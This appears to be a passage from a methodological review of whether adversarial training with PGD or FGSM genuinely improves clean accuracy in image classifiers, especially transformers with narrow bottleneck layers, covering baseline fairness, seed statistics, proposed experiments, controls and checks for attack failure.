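Adversarial fine-tuning has been less successful at raising clean accuracy in image models. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, started from a robust Swin transformer, an image model that processes patches in local windows, and fine-tuned it with FGSM on Caltech256, a set of everyday object photographs. With a budget of 8/255, updating all the weights gave a clean accuracy of 77.9%, while updating only the final classification layer gave 86.7%. Inserting small trainable modules called adapters gave 86.9% and the best robust accuracy. Giving adversarial fine-tuning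 more freedom to change the network seems to have lowered clean accuracy.

Adapters are narrow layers, but information can flow around them, so they are not bottlenecks of the kind in the two-unit transformer. Zhao and Bagchi found that single-step FGSM gave slightly higher clean accuracy than seven-step PGD, by 0.35 points on average at a budget of 4/255 and by 1.21 points at 8/255. These differences don't show whether either method beats standard fine-tuning.

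Many recent claims of better clean accuracy also call for caution, because the comparison is with another adversarially trained model. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, improved both clean and robust accuracy over an adversarially trained baseline by training a classifier to match the internal representations of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. Bai and colleagues report better generalisation on clean data from methods that strengthen the attack gradually, but the improvement is over ordinary PGD training. Such methods recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training usually loses, and standard training may still give higher clean accuracy.

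### How far these cases resemble a narrow network trained with PGD

The table sets the three documented gains beside the result from Second Look Research.

| Case | Loss on clean inputs | Attack budget | Network | Gain over standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp | Yes, with equal weight | 1/255 to 4/255 | 5.3 to 88 million weights | 0.2 to 0.8 points on ImageNet |
| FreeLB | No, but the path starts near the clean input | Small change to word embeddings | Large pretrained language models | 1.1 points on GLUE for BERT-base |
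| Heinrich and colleagues | Yes | 0.1 on the spectrogram's scale | Full-width convolutional networks | 0.03 to 0.04 cmAP on shifted data |
| Second Look Research | No | 2/255 | Transformer with a two-unit layer | 24.4 points on CIFAR-10 |

Like the other cases, the two-unit transformer was trained with a small perturbation budget. Its budget of 2/255 lies in the middle of the range that worked for AdvProp, and may explain why adversarial training did limited damage even at ten units. But a small budget is not enough to raise clean accuracy. Training EfficientNet-B3 on PGD examples alone at 4/255 lowered its clean accuracy by 3.5 points, close to the 4.6 points that the ten-unit transformer lost at 2/255.

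The transformer was trained without clean inputs, and AdvProp's results suggest that this should hurt a small network most. B0 did progressively worse as the recipe moved from AdvProp towards plain PGD. It gained 0.3 points with separate statistics and the weakest attack, lost 0.2 with the strongest attack, and lost about 1.1 when it also used a single set of normalisation layers. B7 gained 0.6 points even with a single set. Extrapolating from these results, one would have predicted a loss for a narrow network trained only on attacked images.

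Separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked pictures matter little for the transformer. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation within each example, so clean and attacked pictures never share them. Separate statistics would matter for a bottlenecked ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation and, after training on PGD examples alone, would process clean test pictures with statistics from attacked ones. The auxiliary-layer test on EfficientNets suggests that this mismatch could by itself lower clean accuracy by two or three points.

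The gains also differ so much in size that it isn't safe to assume they share a mechanism. AdvProp removed about 5% of the errors made by B7, which was among the best ImageNet models at the time. Adversarial training removed 53% of the two-unit transformer's errors, from a much weaker baseline.

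## How to test whether a gain is real and what causes it

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy even when the comparison is fair. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust image classifiers with standard ones of the same or a similar architecture and found a substantial drop in clean accuracy. A weak baseline could produce a gain of any size, including the 24 points that Second Look Research measured at two units.

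### A baseline with too much regularisation

The clean-accuracy gain is the difference in accuracy between the adversarially trained network and the standard-trained one, so a setting that lowers only the standard-trained network's accuracy will look like a benefit of adversarial training. Stevinson and colleagues heavily regularised their bottlenecked networks, with weight decay of 0.1, label smoothing of 0.1, dropout of 0.1, Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions (here two per picture). They kept these settings at every width, although a two-unit layer may need less regularisation than a ten-unit one.

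Label smoothing, for example, lowers the target probability for the right class from 100% to 91% and gives each of the other nine classes 1%. A ten-unit layer can match these targets exactly. In a two-unit layer with ten evenly spaced class directions, the scores of the two neighbouring classes rise along with the right one. Loss is then lowest when the right class gets about 56% and each neighbour about 20%. The predicted label is still correct, but the right class leads by only about 1.0 in score, compared with 4.5 with ten units. Without smoothing, the network could widen that lead by lengthening its activations.

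Weight decay alone also narrows the representation. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers without a bottleneck and counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the 384-dimensional representation. They found 29 at a weight decay of 0.1, 12 at 0.3 and 6 at 2.0. They tried no setting lower than the recipe's, so the effect of removing weight decay is unknown.

Other experiments suggest that such settings don't transfer well between networks or datasets. In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018), shallower and deeper versions of a convolutional network did much worse with weight decay and dropout than without them. *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019) trained networks on 50% and 10% of the data. Those without weight decay and dropout generally did better, and their lead grew as the data shrank, possibly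 because the original researchers had tuned both settings on the full dataset. A fair baseline must therefore be retuned at each width and training-set size.

### Unequal training and selection

A method can also appear to win because it got more training or more attempts. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replaced the PGD search with a penalty on directions in which the network is sensitive. They trained a standard MNIST network for 20 epochs, but they trained the penalised network for up to 70 and kept the one with the best validation accuracy among 25 sets of starting weights.

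The penalised network reached 99.53% accuracy on clean test digits, and the standard network reached 99.48%. With simpler settings, the penalised network had been one to two points behind. The final difference is five digits out of 10,000, which is less than the sampling error of about seven digits. Johnson and Rim call the ordering inconclusive.

Picking the best of 25 runs can have a large effect in a noisier setting. If 25 networks are equally good on average and their accuracies vary normally, the best one will be about two standard deviations above the mean, or 2.4 points if the standard deviation is 1.2 points. Searching over perturbation budgets gives adversarial training a similar advantage if standard training gets no comparable search. Even if none of four budgets changes the expected accuracy, the best of four single runs will beat an average standard run by about 1.2 points.

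Choosing checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) on the test set can favour adversarial training, because its accuracy tends to fluctuate more. Suppose accuracy varies randomly between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.3 points in standard training and 1 point in adversarial training. Reporting the best of ten checkpoints would raise the two figures by about 0.5 and 1.5 points, a false gain of about one point for adversarial training. Researchers can avoid this by choosing checkpoints on separate validation images and using the test set once.

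Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, stopped standard training after five epochs without an improvement in validation accuracy, but allowed seven for adversarial training because it was noisier. The extra epochs favoured the adversarially trained networks, as did computing half their loss on clean pictures. They still had lower accuracy on clean Fashion-MNIST pictures, with 86.0% at a budget of 0.1 and 84.4% at 0.2, against 91.6% for standard training. The networks have only about 50,000 weights, so the result is further evidence against a general gain in clean accuracy in small networks.

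### How many seeds a gain needs

For k runs of each method, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across seeds, the 95% interval on the difference in mean accuracy extends either side by

$$t\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{k}}$$

where t is 2.306 for five runs of each method with equal standard deviations. Stevinson and colleagues report two standard deviations for the two-unit transformer's clean accuracy, 1.2 points in one set of results and 2.2 in another. With 1.2 points for both methods, the interval is 2.306 × 1.2 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.75 points either side. With 2.2 points it is about 3.2.

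To plan an experiment, a researcher needs the reverse calculation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning, uses the standard formula for the number of seeds per method that will usually detect a true difference of Δ:

$$n\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The constant corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds needed. The table applies both formulas to the two-unit transformer and adds the standard deviation of 3.37 points that Second Look Research found after standard training.

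| Standard deviation across seeds | 95% interval with five seeds per method | Seeds per method to detect 2 points | Seeds per method to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | ±1.75 points | 6 | 23 |
| 2.2 points | ±3.2 points | 19 | 76 |
| 3.37 points | ±4.9 points | 45 | 179 |

The true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate from five runs, so these three estimates may all reflect the same amount of noise.

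The gains that Second Look Research found are well outside these limits. With intervals that allow for the two methods' different spreads, the gains are 24.4 ± 4.2 points at two units and 7.3 ± 0.9 points at three. The loss of 1.8 ± 0.9 points at five units also looks real. Five seeds are enough to confirm effects of this size, but not to detect a one-point gain at an intermediate width or in another architecture.

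Changing only the starting weights between runs underestimates the noise. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) measured the sources of variation in five tasks, including CIFAR-10 classification. The choice of training and test examples mattered most, while starting weights usually contributed less than half as much variance. Tuning added about as much variance as the starting weights did. The average of a hundred runs that differed only in starting weights was no more reliable than the average of two fully independent repetitions. Each seed should therefore also change the data split, the order of the images and the random augmentation.

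In one study's simulations, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements. The study suggests accepting a method as better only if it beats the other in at least 75% of paired runs and the result is statistically significant. If both methods have equal, normally distributed noise, the 75% threshold requires a gain of about 0.95 standard deviations, or 1.1 points when the standard deviation is 1.2.

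### The experiment

Beyond checking the training accuracy of the released two-unit networks, a full test would train new ones while varying four factors.

| Factor | Suggested values |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck width | 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 units |
| Perturbation budget | 0 (standard training), 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 |
| Training images from CIFAR-10 | 5,000, 15,000 and 45,000 |
| Training length | 35,000, 105,000 and 315,000 weight updates |

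The middle training length is close to the 300 epochs of the published recipe. The table gives length in updates because a smaller dataset gets fewer updates in the same number of epochs, as happened with STL-10.

Training every combination with five seeds would require 900 networks. A seven-step attack makes each update take about eight times as much computation, so the total would equal about 8,100 standard training runs of the middle length. A smaller plan is to test every width and budget at the full dataset size and middle training length, then vary dataset size and training length only at two and ten units, with budgets of 0 and 2/255. This takes 260 networks and about a fifth of the computation.

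For every network, the researchers should record clean accuracy and clean cross-entropy on both the training and the test images. They should measure training accuracy after training ends, on unblended and unattacked images with dropout off. The accuracy logged during training can't be compared between the methods, because one network sees blended images and the other sees attacked ones.

Accuracy for each class is also useful, because training can leave a network unable to recognize some classes at all. In a nonlinear version of the toy classifier with six classes, Stevinson and colleagues found that some class outputs got stuck at zero and never recovered, and they left out the result.

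*Concave Certificates* (2026) uses part of this design. It reports the train-test accuracy gap over ten runs at each attack budget, for several widths and depths, on 1,000 training images. But its networks had hundreds of units per layer, and the experiment tested whether the gap grows with network size, not whether adversarial training raises clean accuracy.

### Three controls

The first control is random noise with the same ℓ∞ size as the attack. For a budget of 2/255, the researcher adds or subtracts exactly 2/255 at each colour value, choosing the sign at random. This gives the noise an ℓ2 length of about 0.43, the most the budget allows. The noise has a much weaker effect than the attack because its changes mostly cancel. In a unit that sums 3,072 inputs with equal weights, an attack shifts the total by 3,072 steps of 2/255, while random noise typically shifts it by about √3,072 ≈ 55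 steps. If training with noise gives the same gain as training with PGD, the search for damaging changes contributed nothing to the gain.

Random changes to an input can reduce a network's accuracy much less than deliberate ones. Common corruptions such as blur and noise lowered the accuracy of Stevinson and colleagues' two-unit transformers by only about 7 points, while PGD with a budget of 2/255 lowered it by 46.

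The second control is standard training with tuned weight decay. The search should run from zero to above the recipe's 0.1. If standard training improves greatly with less weight decay, the original baseline was over-regularised, which explains some or all of the apparent gain. If it improves with more, the network was overfitting and adversarial training was probably acting as a regulariser. Standard and adversarial training should get the same number of tuning attempts, including for label smoothing, dropout and image blending.

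The third control compares a large network that has one narrow layer with a network that is narrow throughout. Researchers could shrink every layer of the transformer, without adding a bottleneck, until standard training gave about the same clean accuracy as it does with the two-unit bottleneck. If adversarial training helped only the bottlenecked network, the likely cause would be the narrow layer rather than a general lack of capacity. Repeating the test with a two-unit ResNet-50 would show whether the gain depends on the transformer, although the ResNet-50 has little accuracy left to gain.

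### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what the regularisation, underfitting and feature explanations predict for a narrow network that has a real clean-accuracy gain.

| Measurement | Regularisation | Underfitting | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training accuracy after adversarial training | Same or lower | Higher | Slightly lower |
| Train-test gap after adversarial training | Narrower | About the same | Narrower |
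| Gain with more training images | Shrinks | Stays or grows | Shrinks |
| Gain with longer training | Stays or grows | Shrinks if optimisation was unfinished, stays if the loss is mismatched | Stays |
| Random noise instead of the attack | Gives little of the gain | Gives some if any disturbance helps optimisation | Gives almost none |
| Heavier weight decay in standard training | Gives much of the gain | Lowers accuracy | Gives none, or lowers accuracy |

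Clean training accuracy is the most informative measurement because only the underfitting explanation predicts that it will rise. The causes could also act together, in which case part of the gain would come from a better fit to the training data and part from a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

If the gain comes from regularisation, training with random noise should produce little of it, because random noise is a weak regulariser. In linear regression, shifting each input randomly by ε adds ε²‖β‖² to the expected squared error, where ‖β‖ is the length of the weight vector. An attack adds the same term plus one that grows with the size of the error, and this second term is usually much larger when ε is small.

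Varying weight decay is the best way to distinguish the regularisation and feature explanations, which agree on most of the other measurements. Stevinson and colleagues found that heavier weight decay made attacks follow the overlap between class directions more closely. In the transformers without a bottleneck, the correlation between the two rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as weight decay increased from 0.1 to 2.0. They saw the same trend when they narrowed the layer. Heavier weight decay should help if ordinary overfitting causes the errors, but not if interference does.

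Researchers could also count features in the 384-number layer just before the bottleneck, using the method of Bereska and colleagues. If the feature explanation is right, the count should fall as the budget rises at the same widths where clean accuracy improves. A fall at every width, including ten units, would be weaker evidence because clean accuracy drops at that width.

### Checking that the attack works

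If PGD fails to find damaging changes, adversarial training amounts to mild data augmentation. The simplest check is to measure robust accuracy before and after adversarial training, using the same perturbation budget as in training. A real defence should be much more accurate under attack than the standard two-unit networks, which reach 11.5%.

The test attack should be stronger than the training attack. Stevinson and colleagues evaluated their networks with 50 PGD steps and five random restarts, while Second Look Research used seven steps in training. But more steps don't guarantee a strong attack. Johnson and Rim ran PGD on their standard MNIST network 20 times with 1,000 steps each, and it fooled the network on 9.79% of digits. AutoAttack, with the same budget, fooled it on 28.01%.

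Another check is to attack the network without using its own gradients. Those gradients can point PGD in useless directions, which makes the network look more robust than it is. This problem is called gradient masking. To look for it, Johnson and Rim generated adversarial digits on other networks and tested their defended network on them. Its accuracy was 94.94% under direct attack, 97.28% on examples from a second defended network and 98.47% on examples from the standard network. This is the expected order. If examples from the other networks had lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did, the direct attack would have been failing.

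In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) provide six automatic indicators that detect common failures while a gradient attack is running, and a fix for each kind of failure. They tested them on more than 15 models in three application areas. Researchers could run these checks on a sample of images during training as well as at the end, because an attack can work at first and fail later.

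A loss that rises during an attack is a necessary check on a robustness measurement, but not a sufficient one. Durgule recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps at a budget of 0.1 and found that it rose and then levelled off, as it should. His two adversarially trained networks had similar final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, and similar robust accuracies at that budget, 73.0% and 75.3%. At a budget of 0.2, however, one had 8.35% robust accuracy and the other 68.24%. Durgule concludes that smooth loss curves are a poor measure of robustness, but his result mainly shows that a curve at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at another.

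The step at which the network first mislabels each picture is more informative. Durgule's standard-trained network mislabeled most pictures at the first step, while the adversarially trained networks labeled many correctly through all 20. In a bottleneck experiment, researchers could record this step at several points during training. If almost no pictures changed label even early on, before the network had learned to resist the attack, the attack was probably too weak for the training to count as adversarial.
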